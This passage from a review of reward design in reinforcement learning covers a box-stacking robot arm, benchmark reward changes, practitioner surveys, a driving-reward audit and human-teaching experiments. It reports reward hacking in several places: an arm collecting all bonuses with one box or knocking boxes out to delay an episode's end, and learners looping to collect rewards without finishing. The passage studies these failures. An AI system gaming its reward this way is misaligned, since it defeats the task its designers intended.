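In *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated arm to stack three boxes. Their reward is the sum of seven weighted terms. Finishing the stack has a weight of 150, as does a one-time bonus for each box that reaches its place. The distances from boxes to targets and from gripper to boxes are penalties with a weight of 5 each. Smaller terms discourage large actions (0.01) and tilting the gripper (0.1), and another penalises touching the table.

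With all the terms active from the start, the arm succeeded in 0% of attempts after 30 billion steps, which took 45 hours. The researchers then used a curriculum, in which training begins with one box and adds the next once the arm succeeds 90% of the time. Two versions of the curriculum also ended at 0%, but another, which shuffled the order of the boxes in each episode, reached 90% in 20 hours. Nearly the same reward terms therefore led to complete failure or to a good policy, depending on the training procedure. A designer who had tried only the first procedure could easily have blamed the reward weights.

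The weights also affected the results. Anca and colleagues ran an ablation (an experiment that changes one part of a system to see what it contributes) in which they varied the two distance weights together and the two bonus weights together.

| Distance weights | Bonus weights | Bonus divided by distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 30 | The setting used in the main experiments |
| 25 | 150 | 6 | Learned to place one box, then stalled |
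| 5 | 15 | 3 | Learned to place one box, then stalled |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | Found no good policy |

Raising or lowering the distance weights by a factor of five prevented the arm from learning the task. Making the distance penalties larger had the same effect as making the bonuses smaller, which suggests that the ratio between the two kinds of term matters most. But four settings can't show how wide the workable range is, and the original weights had an advantage because the researchers had developed the rest of the method around them.

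In the same project, the arm learned to exploit the reward in two ways. In one, it used a single box to collect all three one-time bonuses. In the other, when the task was to place two boxes, it put the first in position and then used the second to push it out again, which postponed the end of the episode. This would be hard to foresee from the reward formula, because it also depended on when the learner updated its policy. Updates came after a fixed number of steps, which could run past the end of one episode into the next. The first steps of a new episode bring penalties because the boxes start far from their targets, so the arm delayed those penalties by prolonging the current episode.

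Anca and colleagues responded by increasing the bonuses so that finishing would be worth more than stalling. When they increased them too far, the arm threw the boxes towards the targets without building a tower, so they had to find a value in between. Later they replaced the boxes with pieces of different shapes, and the arm at first failed to learn. They gave the network an extra layer and added a reward for grasping, which worked best with a weight of 2. In this kind of trial-and-error design, each repair is reasonable but introduces another number to set.

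### A benchmark whose rewards changed

A tuned reward usually affects one project, but a benchmark's reward affects everyone who uses the benchmark to compare algorithms. Meta-World is a widely used set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or placing an object behind a wall. Its developers replaced its reference rewards after other researchers had begun publishing results with the original ones.

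According to the reconstruction in *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), the original designers wrote one reward, for picking up an object and carrying it over a wall to a goal. It led the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, descend, close the gripper, rise high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal, descend. They adapted this reward to the other tasks by removing the steps that did not apply. The resulting rewards worked reasonably well for some tasks. For others, optimising the reward would never have produced a policy with a high success rate, which makes those rewards invalid in the sense used here. McLean and colleagues do not say how many rewards were invalid.

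*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explains in an appendix that the developers rewrote many of the rewards after users reported problems with them. The new set had four aims. PPO, a standard algorithm, should be able to learn each task within 20 million steps. The rewards should not dictate movements that success does not require, such as rising when there is no obstacle to avoid. They should have similar sizes across tasks, and they should depend only on the current situation, whereas the old reward also depended on whether the gripper had already closed.

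To build the new rewards, the developers turned each condition, such as "the gripper is at the handle", into a number between 0 and 1 that reaches 1 when the condition holds. They combined these numbers and multiplied the result by 10. If PPO did not learn a task well enough, they added conditions until it did. By their account, PPO then reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. This is a clear improvement, but the developers designed the rewards by trial and error, using one algorithm's results as the test. A different algorithm might have led them to different rewards.

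The two sets differ in scale. For the pick-and-place task, the old reward rises to about 1,200 per step on success and the new one to 10. Scale matters when one network learns many tasks, because the network is trained to minimize the square of its prediction errors. If one task has rewards near 1,200 and another near 10, a 10% error on the first counts 14,400 times as much as a 10% error on the second, so the network will mostly learn the first.

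The new rewards overwrote the old ones without clear documentation, and researchers kept copying earlier results into their tables. McLean and colleagues re-ran three algorithms that train a single policy on many tasks, including MOORE, and compared their results with those in the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE. The table gives success rates in per cent on a set of 10 tasks.

| Algorithm | As published in 2024 | Re-run, old rewards | Re-run, new rewards |
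|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

Soft Modularization's published figure came from the old rewards and MOORE's from the new ones. MOORE led by 17 points in those figures. When both algorithms trained on the new rewards, Soft Modularization led by 1.7 points, and on the old rewards it led by 10. (PaCo's published figure matches neither re-run, and the original PaCo paper gave 71.6.) On the full set of 50 tasks, MOORE's published lead of 12 points became a half-point lead for Soft Modularization. This result is less certain because an appendix to *Meta-World+* gives MOORE 72.0% on the same tasks, while the main comparison gives 65.3%.

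Changing the reward raised PaCo's success rate from 26% to 74%, with the same tasks and algorithm. MAML, which learns how to adapt quickly to new tasks, performed about equally well with either set of rewards, probably because its implementation kept the quantities it trained on at a steady size regardless of the rewards' scale.

The false comparisons arose partly from poor record-keeping, so McLean and colleagues recommend explicit version numbers and ask researchers to run competing algorithms themselves. They kept both sets of rewards available and chose not to write a third. Even with better records, researchers would still have to decide which reward makes a comparison fair, because each may suit some algorithms better than others.

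### What 24 practitioners reported

A survey of ordinary practice can include people who have not published accounts of their work. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 22 of them (92%) had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

Asking about the most recent reward was sensible because it keeps people from picking their most memorable one. But with only 24 people in the sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 98%, even if they had been drawn at random from the field. The figure covers reinforcement learning in general, with no separate rate for manipulation. It measures how common the method is, not whether the resulting rewards were bad, and it counts someone who changes a reward twice the same as someone who changes it fifty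 times.

Booth and colleagues explain why the method could cause harm even when the final policy works. Suppose a team tunes a reward while developing a new algorithm, then removes one component to test whether it helps, and performance falls. The component may be useful, or the team may have tuned the reward to suit the algorithm with the component in place. The team cannot tell from this experiment which explanation is right. The second is a case of reward overfitting, which the paper tests for in experiments with software agents and with people.

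### An audit of driving rewards

Asking designers how they work doesn't show whether their rewards are any good. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards themselves in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They arbitrarily picked 10 of these and tried to establish every detail of each reward, mostly by writing to the researchers.

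The audit used eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a reason to look more closely.

| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of acting, with no good argument that they are harmless | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Order of preference | Two outcomes that people rank one way and the returns rank the other | 7 of 9 gave a crash a higher return than staying parked |
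| 3. Tolerance of risk | The chance of failure at which acting is worth no more than doing nothing | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk 16–17-year-old's |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter to people but do not affect the reward | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
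| 7. Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward to improve the learner's performance | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount factor, step length or ending conditions | 1 of 10 papers was thorough |

The shaping rewards encouraged habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes, but each habit can be wrong in a particular situation. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the 10 papers Knox and colleagues studied closely, 8 clearly used shaping. None of the 8 separated the shaping from the reward that defines the task or discussed a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping.

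Most of those papers also evaluated the trained policies by measures other than return. That is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether a car crashes often because the learner failed to maximise the reward or because it maximised a reward that makes crashing worthwhile.

The mild loophole came from a racing game, in which the car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking a faster line. Knox and colleagues suggest that they found no worse loopholes because designers had already caught and removed them by trial and error. An example for the fifth check is a reward for progress that ignores passengers' comfort, which allows violent acceleration. An example for the sixth is a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice.

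Knox and colleagues criticize trial-and-error tuning for two reasons. First, the reward is supposed to define the problem, so changing it to help one solution changes the problem to suit that solution. Second, designers probably test candidate rewards in short training runs, then train for much longer with the one they choose, without having examined its effects over that length. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping rewards that a designer keeps separate from the task reward, and when watching a policy changes the designer's mind about what the task is.

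The result for the seventh check covers only the eight teams that answered, out of 19 papers, although Booth and colleagues later summarised it as covering all the surveyed publications. Eight out of eight is still striking, and it agrees with the survey. But the two are not fully independent, because Knox and other researchers worked on both.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Two of the checks need only arithmetic, and a designer can do them before any training. Suppose a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 50 for a crash. If it crashes halfway, after 100 steps, its return is 50, while a car that never leaves its parking space has a return of 0. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so the reward ranks the two outcomes in the wrong order. In 7 of the 9 papers that gave enough information for this comparison, the published reward had the same fault.

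The other 2 rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they allowed. Let *p* be the chance that a trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

With returns of 100 for success, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash, this becomes 0 = 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.5. Any policy that completes more than half its trips has a higher expected return than staying parked, even if it crashes on all the others. The penalty looks severe because it is as large as the reward for arriving, and many people would probably choose it without a second thought. To lower the break-even rate to one crash in 100 trips, the designer would have to set the return for a crash to −9,900.

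Because trips differ in length, Knox and colleagues converted each result into kilometres per crash:

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right)\times \text{length of a successful trip}$$

The fraction is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half trip driven before the crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres long, *p* = 0.5 corresponds to a crash every 15 kilometres, and *p* = 0.99 to a crash every 995 kilometres. If a successful trip has a return of 100, a designer who wanted no more than one crash per million kilometres would need a crash return of about −10 million.

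For comparison, the researchers estimated how far American drivers travel between crashes that the police record. Their lowest benchmark was a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whom they assumed to have 37 times the crash risk of a sober one. All 9 rewards fell short of it. The strictest would approve of a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that driver. The benchmark is rough, but an error in it would have to be enormous to change the result. (One of the 9 rewards was for the racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it.)

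These calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Including it could make a reward that passes the check fail. In the example with 1 per step and a crash after 100 steps, suppose the penalty is 150. Without discounting, the crash has a return of −50 and the reward passes. With γ = 0.99, the progress is worth about 63 and the penalty only about 55, because the crash comes last. Crashing then has a higher return than staying parked, so the reward fails.

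### Would a harsher penalty stop the car from learning?

A designer might answer that the lenient penalties are deliberate. Early in training, a car crashes on most trips. If it crashes on 90% of them, its expected return is −80 even with the lenient values of 100 and −100, and it would do better to stay parked. With −9,900 for a crash, even a car that completes 95% of its trips has an expected return of −400. Because driving at that level of safety scores worse than staying parked, the car would learn not to move and would never gain the experience it needs to improve.

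In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated mobile robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They left out a collision penalty because, in their tests, it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policies.

Knox and colleagues reply that the objection rests on confusing the definition of the task with a way of learning it. The acceptable level of risk does not depend on how well the car currently drives, so the task reward should contain the full penalty from the outset. To help the learner, a designer can begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty for collisions and raise it to its full value as the driving improves.

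This is a good answer in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. Freitag and colleagues offer some indirect support. They first trained on the rewards for reaching the goal, then added those for smooth movement, steady speed and staying near a planned path. This worked substantially better than using every term from the start, especially when the added terms had large weights. But the added terms did not include collisions, so the experiment does not show that a robot can learn under a severe crash penalty if the penalty is introduced gradually.

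The objection also bears on whether the audit is evidence of designer bias. All 9 rewards erred in the same direction, as one would expect if people systematically underestimate how large a penalty for a rare disaster has to be. But the published rewards could look the same if designers had misjudged nothing and tuned by trial and error. A designer who finds that the car won't move under a harsh penalty but drives under a lenient one would keep the lenient one.

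It is uncertain how far the results carry over to robot arms. Knox and colleagues suspect that similar flaws are common throughout reinforcement learning, but they base this on anecdote and informal conversations. Neither they nor Booth and colleagues audited a collection of manipulation rewards, and the history of Meta-World concerns a single benchmark. A simple success test often captures much of what the designer wants in manipulation, which is an advantage over driving. Popov and colleagues could report that a trained policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials, and an arm that only flipped the bricks would have failed that test. The arithmetic on risk, however, also applies to arms. If the reward is 1 for placing a glass on a shelf and −1 for breaking it, the arm should attempt any placement that is more likely than not to succeed, and a success rate of 60% would mean four broken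 glasses in ten.

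## Controlled studies of people designing rewards

A published reward rarely shows whether a flaw in it began as a misjudgement or as a compromise that got training to work. A controlled study gives better evidence, because everyone works on the same task and the researchers can calculate the best policy under each person's reward. Booth and colleagues, whose survey found that trial and error is the normal method, ran such a study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. They also tested thousands of rewards on software agents. Both experiments used a small grid world, so neither tested rewards on a robot arm.

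### A task with four reward numbers

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, is a version of the food-and-water grid from Singh and colleagues' 2009 experiments. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves between squares. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. The agent cannot eat while thirsty, and the task metric counts the steps on which it is not hungry. Eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking relieves thirst, which then returns with 10% probability on each later step. The agent therefore does best by eating until it gets thirsty, walking to the water, drinking and walking back.

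A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and does not depend on the agent's position. Booth and colleagues list the numbers in the order hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither, so the task metric is the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer has far fewer chances to make a mistake with four numbers than with the fourteen values in the charger-plugging reward.

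### The same reward with different learners

A reward is overfit if it suits one training set-up at the expense of others. Booth and colleagues define this through a comparison. Let *J*(*r*, *D*) be the average task metric of agents trained with reward *r* under settings *D*, which include the algorithm and the discount factor. A reward *r*₁ is overfit to the settings *D*₁ if there is another reward *r*₂ for which

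$$J(r_1,D_1) > J(r_2,D_1) \quad\text{but}\quad J(r_1,D) < J(r_2,D)$$

where *D* stands for a wider range of settings.

To see how common this is, they built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1 and removed those that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained 10 agents on each reward with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values. They repeated this with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and with two learning rates (the fraction of its error that the algorithm corrects at each step). An agent's score was its total steps without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes, so fast learning counted as well as good final behaviour.

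They then ranked the rewards under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of reward pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
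| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that the two rankings agree on 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.8 is therefore only slightly more likely than not to beat it at 0.5.

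Some individual rewards worked well at one discount factor and were nearly useless at another. With [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], agents averaged about 99,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.99 and about 10,000 at γ = 0.5, out of 400,000 steps of training. This is probably because the reward penalises being only hungry slightly more than being both hungry and thirsty, so an agent that drinks receives a larger penalty at each step until it reaches the food. At γ = 0.5, a reward five steps away counts for only 3% of its value, which is too little to make up for the added penalty, so the agent does best by never drinking. The discount factor also changed which behaviour was best in the example of the arm that hovers beside its cube.

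The winner among the 5,196 rewards at γ = 0.99 held up much better in other settings. It was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. In episodes of fixed length, neither change can affect which policy is best. When Booth and colleagues retested the leading rewards 1,000 times each, this one averaged about 107,000 at γ = 0.8, compared with 88,000 for that setting's original winner. At γ = 0.5 it was about level with the original winner. It fell clearly behind only at the higher learning rate, with 54,000 against 77,000. The results at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 were the exceptions among 18 such comparisons. In the other 16, the winner for a setting significantly outperformed a reward from the top three of another setting.

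The comparison of algorithms, including the neural-network methods PPO, A2C and DDQN, used 107 rewards that the study's participants had written, all of them valid when food and water were close together. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], agents trained with DDQN spent 232,055 of a million training steps without hunger, while those trained with A2C spent 107 steps. In 30 further runs, the gap narrowed to roughly 139,000 steps against 15,000. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1].

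That narrowing calls for some caution about the correlations. Each score was an average of only 10 runs, and chance differences in training can change a ranking even when the settings stay the same. Ranking the same rewards twice under identical settings would show how much of the disagreement is noise, but Booth and colleagues report no such baseline. The retests still show that how well particular rewards work depends heavily on the learner, but the near-zero correlations may overstate how widespread the problem is across all rewards.

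### What 30 participants submitted

For the study with people, Booth and colleagues recruited participants at four American research universities. Participants had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. The group consisted of 17 PhD students, 5 master's students, 7 advanced undergraduates and 1 postdoctoral researcher. The paper calls them "experts", which is generous given that almost all were students.

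Each person had an hour and received $40. They worked in a programming notebook, where they chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, then trained agents and watched the results. The notebook plotted the task metric and the return for each episode and showed where the agent spent its time. Participants talked aloud as they worked, and an experimenter took notes. The researchers randomised whether people chose the reward or the algorithm first, to avoid pushing them towards tuning the reward. After 55 minutes, everyone submitted their best combination. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 grid.

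All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward without added guidance, but 29 of the 30 participants added some. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 28 tried at least two.

The researchers used value iteration, rather than training, to check whether a submitted reward was valid. Value iteration calculates a near-optimal policy directly when the rules of the environment are known. They compared how much the agent ate under that policy with how much it ate under the best policy for the sparse reward, and counted the submitted reward as valid only if the two amounts matched.

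| Position of food and water | 6-by-6 grid | 4-by-4 grid | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent corners, easiest layout | 10 of 12 valid | 15 of 18 valid | 25 of 30 |
| Opposite corners, hardest layout | 4 of 12 valid | 10 of 18 valid | 14 of 30 |

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) therefore submitted a reward that was invalid in at least one layout. With a sample this small, the rate among similar people could plausibly be between 36% and 70%. The check was also strict, since any shortfall in eating counted as a failure. The ten participants whose agents ate most during training received a $10 bonus, so it could have been sensible to submit a reward that sped up learning in most layouts but misdirected the agent in the hardest one. Even so, about half the participants failed to specify a very simple task correctly, though they had only four numbers to set and could see a plot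 of the task metric.

The study also tested for overfitting by retraining agents on all of each participant's rewards with DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings. A participant counted as having overfitted if any discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 steps without hunger under any one of the three algorithms. By this criterion, 15 of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout had overfitted. A gap of 20,000 is 2% of the training steps, and for someone who tried four rewards, any of nine comparisons could meet the criterion. When the researchers instead averaged each reward's score over the three algorithms, the figure fell to 11 of 24 (46%).

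Neither version tests the whole definition, because an overfit reward has to do better than the alternative in the setting where the designer tuned it, and the researchers left out the participants' own algorithms and settings. Some of the 15 may have picked the worse of their rewards after a few lucky or unlucky training runs. The consequence for a designer is much the same, but more test runs would correct a poor choice, whereas only tests with other algorithms would expose an overfit reward.

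Participant P20 submitted a reward that did far worse with DDQN than one they had tried earlier. The early reward, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], led to about 138,000 steps without hunger, while the submitted one, [−5, 15, 5, 100], led to about 1,000. Dividing the submitted numbers by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the early reward, so much of the drop probably came from the size of the numbers. Scaling all the numbers equally doesn't change the best policy, but it can disrupt a neural network's training, as it did in Meta-World.

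### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

The notes on what participants said partly explain the invalid rewards. Booth and colleagues labelled every statement and grouped the 990 labels into 212 narrow themes, then 10 broad ones. In one narrow theme, which came up with 83% of participants, people chose the best and worst of the four situations, gave them the highest and lowest numbers, and fitted the other two in between.

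Participant P25 gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered the best state, and −1 for being both, which they considered the worst. P25 also considered thirst worse than hunger, and gave 0.3 for being hungry only and −0.35 for being thirsty only. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

A rough calculation shows how that happens. Call the four rewards *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in the usual order, and suppose the food is *k* steps from the water. A round trip takes *k* steps out while hungry, about ten steps of eating before thirst returns, *k* steps back while hungry and thirsty, and one step to drink. The average reward per step is then

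$$\frac{(k+1)\,b + 9d + c + k\,a}{2k+11}$$

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking receives *b* on every step. The table compares the two for food nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid.

| | Task metric as reward | P25's reward | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty (*a*) | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry only (*b*) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty only (*c*) | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
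| Neither (*d*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average per step for drinking for ever | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average per step for fetching food | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

Under P25's reward, 200 steps of drinking are worth 60 and 200 steps of fetching food about 18. The true gap is wider, because the formula assumes that the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food, but the agent goes nine steps without getting thirsty only 39% of the time.

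Lowering the 0.3 to 0 would not be enough. The trip would then average slightly below zero, because the agent loses 1 on every step of the walk back to the water. Another participant, P5, noticed this effect while working and concluded that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large. A designer may want to penalise that state heavily because it seems like the worst one, but an agent that eats well has to pass through it repeatedly, while an agent that never leaves the water avoids it.

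P23's reward has a subtler flaw, which a designer who tested only on easy layouts would miss. When food is three steps away, fetching it averages about 0.67 per step, compared with 0.5 for drinking. At nine steps, the average drops to 0.48, just below drinking. This matches the study's finding that the reward was valid for adjacent corners and invalid for opposite ones.

P23 also remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function P23 submitted gives 0.5 for that state. About 30% of participants made comments that showed they were considering how rewards accumulate. P23's case suggests that people who understand this can still make the mistake if they don't add up the rewards.

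P25's ranking makes some sense as a judgement about the task, because an agent that isn't thirsty can go and eat, which puts it in a better position than a thirsty one. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reward, which belongs to an experience itself, from value, which is a prediction of the rewards that will follow. P25 estimated the value of each state and entered the estimates as rewards. If P25 had instead used the same four numbers as potentials in a shaping term added to the task metric, the best policy would not have changed.

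Booth and colleagues conclude that participants wrote invalid rewards mainly because they neglected accumulated reward. Their evidence suggests this, but the study did not test it directly. If 83% of 30 people ranked the states and 14 people submitted a reward valid in every layout, at least nine people did both, so ranking does not always lead to an invalid reward. To test the conclusion directly, researchers would have to ask some randomly chosen participants to add up the rewards for a few behaviours before submitting, then compare their results with everyone else's.

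### Rewards as messages

People who have never studied reinforcement learning make a similar mistake when they train a virtual dog. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked what teachers mean by a reward. A teacher might intend a treat as an incentive that the dog will try to get more of, or as a message that the last move was right. The two intentions lead to the same feedback for a single action, but can lead to different feedback over a sequence of actions.

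The experiments used a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started at the bottom left and had to follow a path up and then right to a house at the top right, avoiding four garden tiles. If a teacher gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one, the dog can gain reward by walking in a loop. It goes up, up and right along the path, down twice through the garden, and then left back to the start. That makes four correct moves and two wrong ones, for a net gain of 2. This feedback teaches the route perfectly if the dog treats it as messages about which moves are correct, but a dog that maximises reward will repeat the loop forever and never enter the house.

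In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online watched 24 different dogs make one move each. They responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to treats (+1). Thirty-six of them gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop. The researchers based this count on the participants' own answers about which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing, so it did not depend on treating a scolding as exactly half a shock. On average, the six-step loop earned the dog 1.20. A repeat with 80 people found loops in the feedback of 36 of the 40 whose scale offered only physical rewards and punishments, and 35 of the 40 whose scale offered only words.

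The responses fell into two large groups. Fifteen people rewarded steps towards the house and punished steps away from it. Sixteen judged only the tile being stepped onto, so they rewarded any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. This second approach is very close to what P25 did, since the reward depends on how good it is to be somewhere and not on where the behaviour leads.

Teachers might avoid such loops when they work with one dog over time. Ho, Littman and colleagues had 37 people train a dog that improved over several days regardless of their feedback. They first reported some of these data in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). On the last day the dog walked the loop, and 24 of the 37 people still gave it a net reward. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. By then the average net reward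 had fallen to 0.19, which is not reliably different from zero. People do reduce their rewards as a learner masters the task, but here they did so slowly and never stopped rewarding the intermediate steps.

In the last set of experiments, the learner responded to feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people each and assigned each person to teach one of six learning programs. Two programs treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted, and four maximised it as reward. All six could learn the task from simulated teachers that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished mistakes. Human teachers got every kind of learner to stay on the path, but the reward-maximising learners often collected rewards along the path without going into the house, and success was more common with the programs that treated feedback as evidence. The results were similar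 when the learner was a virtual child instead of a dog.

People did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps any faster when the learner was exploiting them. The results also depended on the type of learner. Among the reward-maximisers, programs that planned ahead were harder to train than programs that learned by trial and error. The planners were more capable, but they did worse at the task the teacher had in mind because they were better at finding the loops.

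These results don't show that the teachers were irrational. Ho and colleagues argued in 2017 that feedback between people works best as information about which actions are worthwhile. For example, a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences may go on writing them after the praise stops, though a learner that only maximised reward would have no reason to. Teaching this way works when the learner infers what the teacher means, but fails with a program that only maximises the reward it receives. Booth and colleagues' participants knew their learner was a program of this kind, yet their results look similar. However, the teachers had to react to each move as it happened, which makes it hard to think about total reward, whereas Booth and colleagues' participants were writing a formula and could stop and calculate.

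### Generous trainers and short-sighted learners

Earlier work found a related pattern among people who train agents by pressing reward and punishment keys. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) examined data from two experiments with Tetris and a simple driving task. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, including eight Tetris trainers whose agents could barely play. The other trainer gave equal amounts.

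If most feedback is positive, some repeatable loop of actions probably yields positive total reward, and an agent that values future reward will find it. Knox and Stone modeled the feedback of each of the 19 trainers in the driving task, which was to rock an underpowered car back and forth until it reached the top of a hill. They then had an agent learn from each model at various discount factors (γ). All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. The agents performed best when they discounted future reward heavily, even though they then collected less reward in total.

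The trainers in that experiment had worked with a fully short-sighted agent, so they may have adapted their feedback to it. A further experiment avoided this problem by having people train an agent live at one of five discount factors (γ), with 42 people remaining after exclusions. Agents with γ = 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. Knox and Stone reported that 86.6% of trainers gave feedback that contained a profitable loop.

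These trainers adapted to some extent, though usually too late or too little. Everyone who trained an agent with γ = 0 gave more reward than punishment, while most people who trained one with γ of 0.99 or higher gave more punishment. One person reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. The tendency to reward more than punish is therefore not a fixed trait.

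Changing the learner's task helped more. In another experiment, the agent returned to the start after reaching the goal and kept collecting reward, so finishing no longer stopped the reward. Performance was then generally good at every discount factor below 1. The same kind of feedback did much less harm, even though the trainers were no better at adding up rewards.

Knox and Stone also worked on the Hungry Thirsty study, and they had described human feedback as short-sighted before it began. A different group ran the dog-training experiments and reached a compatible conclusion, so the pattern is less likely to reflect one team's way of reading its data.

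### Is it a cognitive bias?

These experiments provide some of the measurements missing from Hu and colleagues' remark about cognitive bias. The best-supported candidate for a designer bias is the tendency to reward progress without checking whether the rewards for partial progress add up to more than the reward for finishing. It appears in 36 of 39 dog trainers and in most of Knox and Stone's trainers, and it fits what most of the Hungry Thirsty participants said while they worked. The errors are also consistent in direction, with the learner earning too much for intermediate states.

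The evidence on people who write reward formulas is still incomplete. Booth and colleagues counted how many people ranked states and how many submitted invalid rewards, but did not report how many of the 16 invalid rewards gave too much reward to an intermediate state. Those from P23 and P25 did, but two examples cannot establish a rate. Some of the others may have been invalid for unrelated reasons, such as a poorly chosen discount factor, which the validity check also covered.

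Nearly all the participants shaped their rewards, but the data do not show that this systematic habit reflects a flaw in reasoning. Most of them had probably learned from experience or courses that sparse rewards are hard to learn from, which is usually true in manipulation. Shaping was unnecessary and often harmful in this task, so they were probably applying good advice where it did not hold. The habit might disappear if designers routinely tried the sparse reward first.

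Overfitting does not need a psychological explanation at all. A program that searched for the highest score with one algorithm would overfit too.

Two familiar biases seem likely to affect reward design, but none of these experiments tested for them. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen first. Designers have plenty of opportunity for it, since 15 of the 24 practitioners in the survey had started from a reward that someone else had written. But starting from a colleague's reward is also a sensible way to save time. To detect anchoring, researchers would have to give designers different starting values at random and see whether the final rewards stay near them. (Ho and colleagues do use the word "anchored", but for people's preference for the five labelled points on the feedback scale.)

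Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A designer might watch only the episodes in which the arm succeeds, or blame the algorithm when a favourite reward fails. In the Hungry Thirsty sessions, about half the participants named a specific fault before they changed a reward, so many of them were looking for problems. They may still have overlooked evidence against rewards they liked, and testing for this would require a record of which runs each designer chose to watch.

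### From a grid to a robot arm

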